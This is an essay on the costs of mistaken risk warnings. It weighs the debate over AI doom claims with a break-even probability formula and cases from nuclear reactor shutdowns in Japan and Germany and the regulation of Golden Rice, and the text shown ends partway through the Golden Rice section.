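# The Costs of False Alarms About AI Risk

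## What false alarms are and why skeptics count their cost

A false alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is a warning of harm from AI that the evidence did not justify at the time. Most of the argument is about doom claims, meaning claims that AI may kill or permanently disempower most or all of humanity. Researchers, company heads and campaigners have made such claims in open letters, interviews and newspaper essays, and some of them have asked governments to pause development of the most capable systems. Critics answer that a warning that proves wrong also does harm, so people who want restrictions should first meet a high standard of evidence. Similar disputes have run for decades over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccines.

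Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have written one of the fullest versions of the critics' case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform economies over decades while people and organisations stay in control of it. They also expect it to bring the troubles that earlier technologies brought, including inequality. They worry that drastic measures against an uncontrollable AI would make those troubles much worse if no such AI is coming.

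### What a mistaken warning can cost

The most direct cost of a false alarm is that people receive a benefit late or never. People accept a precaution before anyone has demonstrated the harm, so they bear its restrictions or expense whether or not the harm is real. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benefits of AI will come slowly even without extra obstacles. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their plants around production lines. A rule that discourages such experiments lengthens the wait. They concede that nobody can reliably measure the loss, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the losses a delay would cause.

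Rules can also come too early. Legislators who regulate a young technology have to guess at its categories, and the law then tends to fix those categories in place. A statute that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that merely reads scanned forms. A compute threshold, which applies a rule to every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, involves a similar guess. Early rules may also lock in incumbents, since a large firm can afford the fixed costs of licences and audits and a newcomer cannot. A ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose release nobody can undo, would also favour incumbents. Kapoor and Narayanan see that concentration as a safety problem, because when many products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft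 Windows in the 2000s. They do not oppose regulation as such, and they credit the US law of 2000 that gave electronic signatures legal force with helping online commerce to grow.

Warners also risk their credibility. People who have heard several unfulfilled predictions may ignore the next one, even if it is correct. Researchers have tried to measure this effect for tornado warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, made the complaint harshly in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), predicting that the warners would never admit a mistake if the catastrophe failed to arrive. She also repeated policy analyst Adam Thierer's charge that they almost never discuss what their remedies would cost. Her piece is a polemic, but Thierer's charge is fair to test, since anyone can check whether a proposal estimates its costs.

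Skeptics also argue that false alarms divert attention. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), advocates of "responsible development" see talk of extinction as a distraction from nearer and more serious risks such as misinformation and lost jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan add discrimination, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They also argue that officials who treat bioterrorism as an AI problem may focus on restricting models and neglect controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which would work against any attacker, with or without AI.

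In their strongest case, the skeptics argue that the burdens of acting arrive soon and fall partly on people who never accepted that AI poses such a danger, that some of the measures make other dangers worse, and that the harm from AI remains a conjecture. This case does not depend on doom being impossible.

### Unjustified warnings and harms that did not occur

A warning is a false alarm if the evidence available at the time didn't support it, whatever happens afterward. If an engineer's measurements support a one in ten chance that a dam will fail this winter, reporting that risk is not a false alarm, even though the dam will probably hold. Someone who predicts the collapse because of a dream has raised a false alarm even if the dam breaks.

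A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. Afterwards, such a prevented disaster can look just like a false alarm, since money was spent and nothing happened. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the precaution, and people often dispute such estimates for years.

The opposite error is false reassurance, a judgement that something is safe enough when the evidence does not support it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI and science, gives an example from early 2020 in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). By his account, doctors looked for studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people and found none. Although they also had no evidence that it could not spread this way, they told the public there was no evidence that it did and opposed quarantine measures.

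### The break-even probability

A short calculation puts the cost of a needless precaution beside the cost of an avoidable harm. Let p be the probability of the harm, L its size, C the cost of the precaution, and e the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C for certain and still face what remains of the risk, so their expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. The precaution pays when

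C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

The break-even probability is C/(eL). If the harm would cost 100 (L), and the precaution costs 1 (C) and works perfectly (e = 1), the break-even probability is 1%. If the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk (e = 0.1), the probability rises to 10%. If it removes only a hundredth (e = 0.01), the probability reaches 100%, and the precaution is worth its cost only if the harm is otherwise certain to happen.

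Much of the dispute over AI is about the values of these four variables. Lost benefits and premature rules raise C. A restriction that foreign laboratories or anonymous downloaders can evade has a low e. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restricting access to AI tends to increase the danger, e is negative, and no probability of harm would justify the restriction.

The size of L depends partly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the loss to people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. On the impersonal view, L can be so large that the break-even probability falls almost to zero, and the formula would justify nearly any precaution against nearly any story about extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan liken this to Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small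 the chance that God exists. The comparison is a much weaker objection when the stakes are finite, and they concede that with billions of lives at risk even a 1% probability would imply drastic policies. Their case therefore has to rest on the other terms, especially p.

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers' expectations, argues that warnings can be worthwhile even if most are false alarms. If losing a flock to wolves is a hundred times worse than responding to a warning, she reasons, then it is worth responding to up to ninety-nine false alarms for each attack prevented. The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but people now also use "crying wolf" for honest fears that came to nothing. Grace thinks this makes those who see a real danger afraid to mention it. A warning about something terrible is worth giving while the probability is still low, so most good warnings will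 not be followed by a disaster.

One reply is that the shepherd does not respond alone. Saving the flock may be worth a hundred times the trouble to him but only ten times the trouble to the neighbours who must run up the hill. If one warning in twenty is real, each response is worth, on average, five times the trouble to the shepherd but only half the trouble to a neighbour. The neighbours will sensibly stay at home, and nobody will help on the day the wolf comes. This may be the better picture for AI, because the people who warn and the people who would have to give something up (such as developers and users of open models) are often different, with different estimates of L and C.

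Grace does not want to excuse endless alarms, so she proposes that people collect and score the predictions of each warner or movement. The public could then discount warnings from those with bad records by the right amount, instead of mocking every warning that didn't come true. Scorers would have to allow for disasters that were prevented, and for warners who can never be proven wrong because they name no date.

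### Believing a claim and acting on it

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the evidence a scientist demands should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad an error would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be, before the first atomic detonation, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

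This problem is called inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traced the problem through laboratory research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats and test whether they develop more cancer than undosed ones. If the statistical standard is lax, toxicologists will more often report an effect that does not exist, and regulators will burden industry needlessly. A stricter standard means they will more often miss a real effect, and regulators will leave the public exposed. Changing the standard cannot reduce both errors at once. A larger experiment would, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

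Pathologists faced the same choice when they judged which rats had tumours. Three sets of experts examined the liver slides from an influential 1978 dioxin study and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result. An expert who calls every doubtful slide cancerous rather than harmless has, in effect, chosen to risk a false alarm rather than false reassurance.

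Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the stakes to whoever chooses an action. Suppose tests give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the threshold. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend a similar division. They argue that officials can reasonably act on merely plausible advice when waiting would cause certain harm, and that scientists need not become more confident in the claim as a result.

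Douglas doubts that estimating a probability can be separated so neatly from deciding how to act on it. Experts have already judged the borderline slides before a probability reaches an official, who cannot redo those judgments. Her objection shows that the costs of error affect the evidence itself, but a standard for believing still differs from a standard for acting, and much of the AI debate confuses the two. A person may think extinction by AI improbable and still favour a precaution because the probability exceeds the break-even point. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely may oppose the same precaution because it would remove so little of the risk.

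Skeptics may fairly ask for strong evidence before anyone believes that AI will kill everyone. But the break-even formula doesn't justify requiring equally strong evidence before anyone acts, because the worse the harm, the lower the probability at which acting is worthwhile. To require that much evidence before action, skeptics need another reason.

### When an intervention is extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan offered such reasons in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again for the Knight Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their comparison of AI with ordinary technologies in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted much of what they say about jobs, but he thought AI's risks were strange enough to justify rules that keep dangerous products off the market. Kapoor and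 Narayanan reply that the more of three features an intervention has, the more extraordinary it is and the stronger the justification it needs.

A government may restrict people as a precaution, without clear evidence that the anticipated harm will occur or take the predicted form. The case for the restriction weakens further if a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk.

A restriction on AI may burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm. If a government stops a company from releasing a model because criminals could misuse it, the company and every legitimate user bear the burden. This concern is strongest when the danger is misuse. Many doom claims are about systems that escape their makers' control, and in that case the developer is more directly responsible.

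It may also use emergency declarations or executive orders to bypass the legislatures, courts and public consultation meant to hold officials to account when they limit liberty.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, and they regard US export controls on AI chips as a modest step, but they fear escalation. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspection, and even some military confrontation, but it was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a government determined to keep a capability scarce would soon have to control open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps publication. In the formula, e is small and C keeps growing. They want anyone who calls for extraordinary measures to state where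 the measures would stop.

Skeptics recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. This is a good example of the harm precaution can do, although restricting encryption too little would have been a survivable mistake.

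The skeptics' alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures help against attacks from any source and leave AI companies free to release products. They would do less against the disasters that doom claims describe, from which nobody recovers.

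### Probabilities without a basis

None of this helps an official who has no usable value for p. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no such value exists. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter from past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles human extinction by AI. A forecaster can also use a reliable model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how it is governed, so forecasters are left with personal judgement.

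Those judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, tried to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Under the illustrative 1% threshold above, the typical expert would take the precaution and the typical superforecaster would not.

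Scoring past predictions, as Grace proposes, would normally show whom to trust, but Kapoor and Narayanan use a thought experiment to show why it fails for rare disasters. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%, and so vastly exaggerates the least likely events. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by very little, so chance hides the difference. These totals are high because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, they would share most of the luck, and the total would drop to roughly a hundred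 thousand, which is still more than anyone will make. Grace's scheme could work for warnings about specific, frequent harms, but it cannot distinguish a careful estimate of extinction from an inflated one.

They also suspect that forecasters' risk estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into the field, and under one common scoring rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so it is prudent to guess high. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who would restrict freedom. They think officials should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

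The best-known objection to reasoning from ignorance is in Alexander's essay, which was a response to the economist Tyler Cowen and came out before Kapoor and Narayanan's. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and that would not be reassuring. History does not settle the question either. None of a hundred or so major inventions has destroyed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander says that every time a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, it wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. His own estimate of the risk was 33%.

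Kapoor and Narayanan do not commit the fallacy in its plain form. They say that the numbers are too weak to justify coercion, not that the risk is small, and they largely agree with Alexander that one can assign probabilities to unique events. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction raises it. Kapoor and Narayanan's rule requires a policy to do good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader thought it should also require the policy to do good if the risk is high. That addition would make the rule more even-handed and harder to satisfy. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low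 priority.

If the two sides disagree about facts, more evidence might narrow the gap. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyze the arguments that guests on a popular technology podcast made about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about the present state of the technology. They disagreed about forecasts and causes, and only rarely about values. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and on whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the pattern suggests that the disagreement over extinction is mostly about p and e, and much less about L.

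## Nuclear power after the reactor accidents

Economists can roughly estimate both sides of the break-even formula for nuclear power, because the feared accidents happened and several governments then closed working reactors. Three accidents did the most to turn governments and the public against nuclear power.

### Three accidents and their tolls

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, but for several days officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor vessel would explode. This was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion,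 as some engineers pointed out at the time. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area. The average dose to people nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray, and most researchers think the radiation killed nobody. The commission stopped issuing licences for about a year and then demanded better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans.

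Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 operators running a test lost control of a reactor whose design made it unstable at low power. The reactor exploded and, because it had no full containment building, spread radioactive material over much of Europe for about ten days. Some thirty workers and firefighters died within months. Thousands of people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually cure. The total number of cancer deaths is uncertain. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, estimated up to 4,000 among the 600,000 most exposed people, and some estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands. Nobody can check these figures directly, because a few thousand extra cancers can't be detected among the millions that Europeans develop anyway.

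Fear of radiation from Chernobyl also did harm far from the reactor. Greek physicians led by Dimitrios Trichopoulos estimated in 1987 that women in Greece had ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies because they feared radiation damage, although the doses were far too small to justify ending a pregnancy. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the same year, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors.

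On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people. The government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation, and one projection puts the eventual number of radiation deaths at 130. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the evacuation killed many of them, especially elderly patients moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. In 2015, the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun used figures from local authorities to count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Fukushima Prefecture's official count of "disaster-related" deaths is above 2,300, but it also includes people displaced by the earthquake or tsunami.

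### Cold homes in Japan

Within 14 months of the accident, Japan was producing no nuclear power. Utilities restarted old coal, gas and oil plants, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because electricity became more expensive.

The researchers compared regions to estimate what would have happened without the shutdown. Ten regional monopolies sold electricity to households and needed government permission, based on their costs, to raise prices. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 33% in Hokkaido, which had drawn 44% of its power from reactors, but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had drawn 3%. Cities where prices rose little therefore gave a rough indication of what would have happened elsewhere if prices had stayed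 lower.

The economists used monthly records from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. They estimated how much less electricity households used as prices rose, comparing each city with itself in the same month of other years. Then they measured how much deadlier very cold weather became when electricity cost more. Most heating in Japan runs on electricity, and people used less of it. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so if everyone else responded the same way, the national figure would be about 4,500.

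In the working paper, the three economists concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The journal version has a milder title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021). Its abstract still reports the extra deaths in cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

In that comparison, the economists counted the evacuation deaths as part of the accident's toll, but if officials moved frail people whom the radiation would hardly have harmed, some of those deaths were also due to precaution. The shutdown did not cause all of the price rises. Prices in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, went up by 14%, and oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012.

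Closing reactors in 2012 could save lives only by preventing future accidents. On the rough national figure, the shutdown caused about 4,500 deaths in four years, while the accident caused about 1,360, counting both evacuation deaths and projected cancer deaths. To prevent more deaths than it caused, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents like Fukushima in those four years. Even if it caused only half of the 4,500 deaths, it would have had to prevent more than one.

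### Coal in place of German reactors

In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's reactors. After Fukushima, it closed the oldest ones within days and then passed a law to close the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the closures by simulating a Germany that had kept its reactors.

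Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the economists trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They ran the model once with the reactors closed and once with them open, and took the difference as the estimated effect of the phase-out. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables.

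The published estimate of the social cost is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The 2019 working paper had put the cost at about $12 billion a year and the extra deaths at about 1,100 a year. Even the top of the published range is well below the earlier total, so the figure of 1,100 deaths, which newspapers have often repeated, should be treated as superseded. Jarvis and his colleagues still think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to be worthwhile.

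Other estimates of the German toll vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026. The group assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal until 2023, replaced the lost nuclear power.

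Defenders of the phase-out dispute that assumption. According to *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn*, the policy did not raise emissions on balance, because closing the reactors sped up investment in renewables and made clean technology cheaper worldwide. Two studies test this by comparing Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble it before the closures. Renuart and Li (2025), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, conclude that the closures made pollution worse. Germany's nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 7% between 2010 and 2015, but they find that the fall would have been larger without the shutdown. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, also found higher carbon emissions at first, but the gap narrowed as renewables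 grew and had disappeared by 2023.

The defenders are therefore partly right about where Germany ended up. But the fact that the gap closed in 2023 does not undo the pollution that people breathed before then. It also doesn't settle whether Germany could have built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors, in which case it could have closed coal plants instead.

### What people knew in 2011

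Judging the shutdowns by their results alone would be unfair to the officials who ordered them. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst-case scenario for the prime minister in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to evacuate. The Fukushima plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, but had not built defences against one. This false reassurance gave Japanese officials good reason to doubt other operators' claims about their own reactors. Serious accidents are also not vanishingly rare. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimated an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima, somewhere in the world, within fifty years.

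Stopping the reactors to inspect them was reasonable on this evidence, but keeping nearly all of them idle for years is harder to defend. Japan's economy ministry put the cost of replacing nuclear power at about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014. In 2016 it estimated that compensation, clean-up and dismantling at Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen. Seven years without reactors would cost about as much as another accident like Fukushima. Japan had suffered one such accident in some 45 years of commercial nuclear power. At that accident rate, the shutdown cost roughly six times what it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely.

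The calculation leaves out deaths on both sides, and fuel was unusually expensive in those years. An accident that emptied Tokyo could have cost far more than six times as much as the Fukushima accident, so someone who thought that outcome fairly likely could have defended the shutdown. But higher sea walls and waterproof generators would have removed much of the same risk at a small fraction of the cost.

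The case for closing reactors in Germany because of Fukushima was weaker. Reactors in Bavaria face no threat from tsunamis, and in May 2011 Germany's own Reactor Safety Commission found the country's plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. The accident was a reason to check that finding, but it was otherwise little evidence of danger in Germany. Many Germans opposed nuclear power for reasons unrelated to Fukushima, such as the lack of a permanent store for nuclear waste, and an earlier government had agreed a phase-out in 2002. However, the timing of the closures did depend on the accident.

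### Fear and the cost of construction

The decline of nuclear power began before the accidents, though opponents of precaution sometimes blame the accidents for all of it. American utilities ordered no reactors for three decades after 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, borrowing was expensive, and construction costs were climbing. Construction starts worldwide also peaked in the mid-1970s.

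Supporters of nuclear power reply that fear raised the costs because regulators kept adding requirements, builders had to alter half-finished plants, and delays added interest. This is plausible for the American reactors under construction in 1979. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the rise in American costs. Expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the extra supervision may itself have been a response to regulators, so nobody can determine exactly how much of the increase came from fear and how much from poor management.

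Later projects suggest that cost would have been a serious obstacle even without much public fear. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had political support and regulatory approval, yet they opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original budget. South Korea, by contrast, brought its costs down by building the same few designs repeatedly. Japan's government now allows new reactors, but the power companies are hesitant, according to Ziegler (2026), *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*.

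Fear and politics account for most of the closures in Italy and Germany and for the long shutdown in Japan. Construction cost cannot explain why governments closed finished reactors, because the owners had already paid to build them. Money was at least as important as fear and politics for the reactors that were never built. A skeptic who adds up the harm from false alarms may therefore count the German and Japanese deaths, with the reservations above, but not all the coal burned worldwide since 1979.

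### Japan and Germany in 2026

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. By October 2026 its utilities had restarted 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The latest is at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the restart is helping Japan meet demand for electricity during a global oil crisis. Yamaguchi also reports that the cooling pools for used fuel at three plants, including this one, will be full in five years, and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal. In November TEPCO put off restarting a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa by more than a year because it had fallen behind in building a required anti-terrorism facility (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti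 bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, 2026).

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and politicians still argue about whether the phase-out was a mistake. A former finance minister claimed this spring that the phase-out had done the country no harm, and Brussels Signal (2026), a news site, responded with an estimate of 19,200 premature deaths over the past decade.

The phase-out was still popular, with 81% of Germans supporting it in a 2015 survey. Deschenes thinks one reason is that an accident is visible and frightening, especially to people who remember Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. People also seem to accept scattered risks more readily than concentrated ones. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) gives the example of road accidents in France, which kill more than 3,000 people a year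 but cause less emotion than plane or train crashes that kill far fewer.

The deaths from the shutdowns were scattered. In Japan they occurred over several winters, mostly among people far from Fukushima. In Germany they came from years of slightly dirtier air. Economists found them only by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, and they published their first results eight years after the closures.

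## Golden Rice and the regulation of genetically modified crops

Economists could estimate the deaths from the reactor closures because the reactors had run for decades. When a precaution keeps a product from ever reaching people, nobody knows how well the product would have worked. Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, is the best-known example. Its supporters blame opponents of genetic engineering for the deaths of children, and critics of that claim reply that for most of its history the rice was not ready to plant.

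Rice plants make beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, in their leaves but not in the grain. The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Golden Rice has two added genes that restart beta-carotene production in the grain, which turns it yellow. Its developers meant it for children who eat mostly rice and get too little vitamin A. The deficiency weakens their resistance to infections such as measles and can blind them. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that more than 125 million children under five had the deficiency. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from it each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

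### From the laboratory to the Philippine courts

The biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer and their colleagues reported the first version of Golden Rice in 2000. It soon appeared on the cover of Time, and biotechnology companies, which then had no crop of particular use to the poor, featured it in their advertising. Seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in January 2001, and breeders there began crossing the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow.

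In February 2017 IRRI and the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied to field-test Golden Rice and to have it approved as food. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, objected, and regulators did not permit the field trials until May 2019. By then, according to PhilRice, food-safety authorities in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had cleared the rice. The Philippine regulator cleared it as food in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially.

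The opponents asked the Supreme Court in October 2022 for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The justices issued the writ and sent the case to the Philippine Court of Appeals for a hearing. On 17 April 2024 the appeal judges revoked the permit and barred commercial growing until government agencies proved the rice safe and complied with all legal requirements. The Daily Tribune's *DA no comment on CA's GMO verdict* (2024) reported that the judges cited "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties". They amended their decision that August but upheld the ban.

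They also pointed to a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects on the environment. No new crop could pass that test, however small its risk or large its benefit, so the test leaves no room for a break-even calculation. In NAST PHL's *More National Scientists, Academicians and Top Scientists Signed* (2024), members of the country's science academy complained of needless delay. The demand that agencies follow the law is easier to defend, since a court may enforce it whether or not the rice is dangerous.

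In December 2025 the ban was still in force and the Supreme Court was still reviewing it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), which cited the US Department of Agriculture. Government projects to distribute the rice had stopped. In April 2026, however, regulators approved another engineered rice from PhilRice and IRRI, with extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG soon called for its suspension, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reported. The network says the court cases exposed weak safety rules. It also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and that engineered seeds would leave small farmers in debt to corporations, two objections that safety tests cannot resolve.

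### The estimate for India

Wesseler and Zilberman, both agricultural economists, estimated how much health India lost to the delay in the ten years from 2002. They measured this in disability-adjusted life years, which add years lost to early death to years lived with illness or blindness, weighted by severity. Alexander Stein and colleagues had earlier put India's burden from vitamin A deficiency at about 2.3 million such years annually, including those lost to some 71,600 child deaths. On Stein's pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these life-years annually, or 9% of the burden. Ten years of delay would therefore mean 2.04 million life-years lost. Discounted at 3% a year, as is common in health economics, the total was 1,424,680.

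The economists also worked out how much the Indian government must have feared the rice. They valued a life-year at only $500 and still found a net benefit of about $2.8 billion, against costs of about $20 million for publicity and continued breeding. A government that turns down such a bargain, they reasoned, must expect some further cost, which might be political. It can approve the rice now or wait to learn whether its fear is justified. Let N be the net benefit, G the feared cost, μ the discount rate, h the yearly rate at which an answer arrives, and q the probability that the fear proves groundless. Waiting is the better choice when

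G > N × (μ + (1 − q)h)/(μ + h).

Wesseler and Zilberman assumed an average wait of ten years (h = 0.1) and even odds (q = 0.5). These values make the fraction 0.61 and G at least $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over the decade. They took this sum as a sign of the opposition's economic power. But opposition is the only reason for delay in the model, so even if a government was only waiting for a rice that grew well, the delay would still be attributed to the opposition.

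### Whether the rice was ready in 2002

The life-year figure does not depend on that formula, but it requires a Golden Rice that Indian farmers could have planted in 2002, which breeders did not have. Stone and Glover, who study farming and technology, traced the breeding work in *Disembedding grain* (2016). The seeds that reached IRRI in 2001 belonged to a subspecies common in the United States, so breeders had to cross the trait into the very different rices of tropical Asia. They first harvested Golden Rice from an open field in 2004.

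The new genes land in a different place in the plant's DNA each time scientists insert them, and the place can affect how the plant grows. Breeders call each successful insertion an event. By 2008 IRRI was running confined trials of nine events, and from 2011 to 2013 it tested the most promising one more widely. The grain contained enough beta-carotene, but the plants yielded less on average than the local varieties farmers already preferred, according to SEARCA's *Work on Golden Rice focuses on raising yield*. In 2017 Indian breeders led by Haritha Bollinedi reported that the same event had stunted Swarna, one of India's most popular varieties, because the insertion had disrupted a gene involved in growth.

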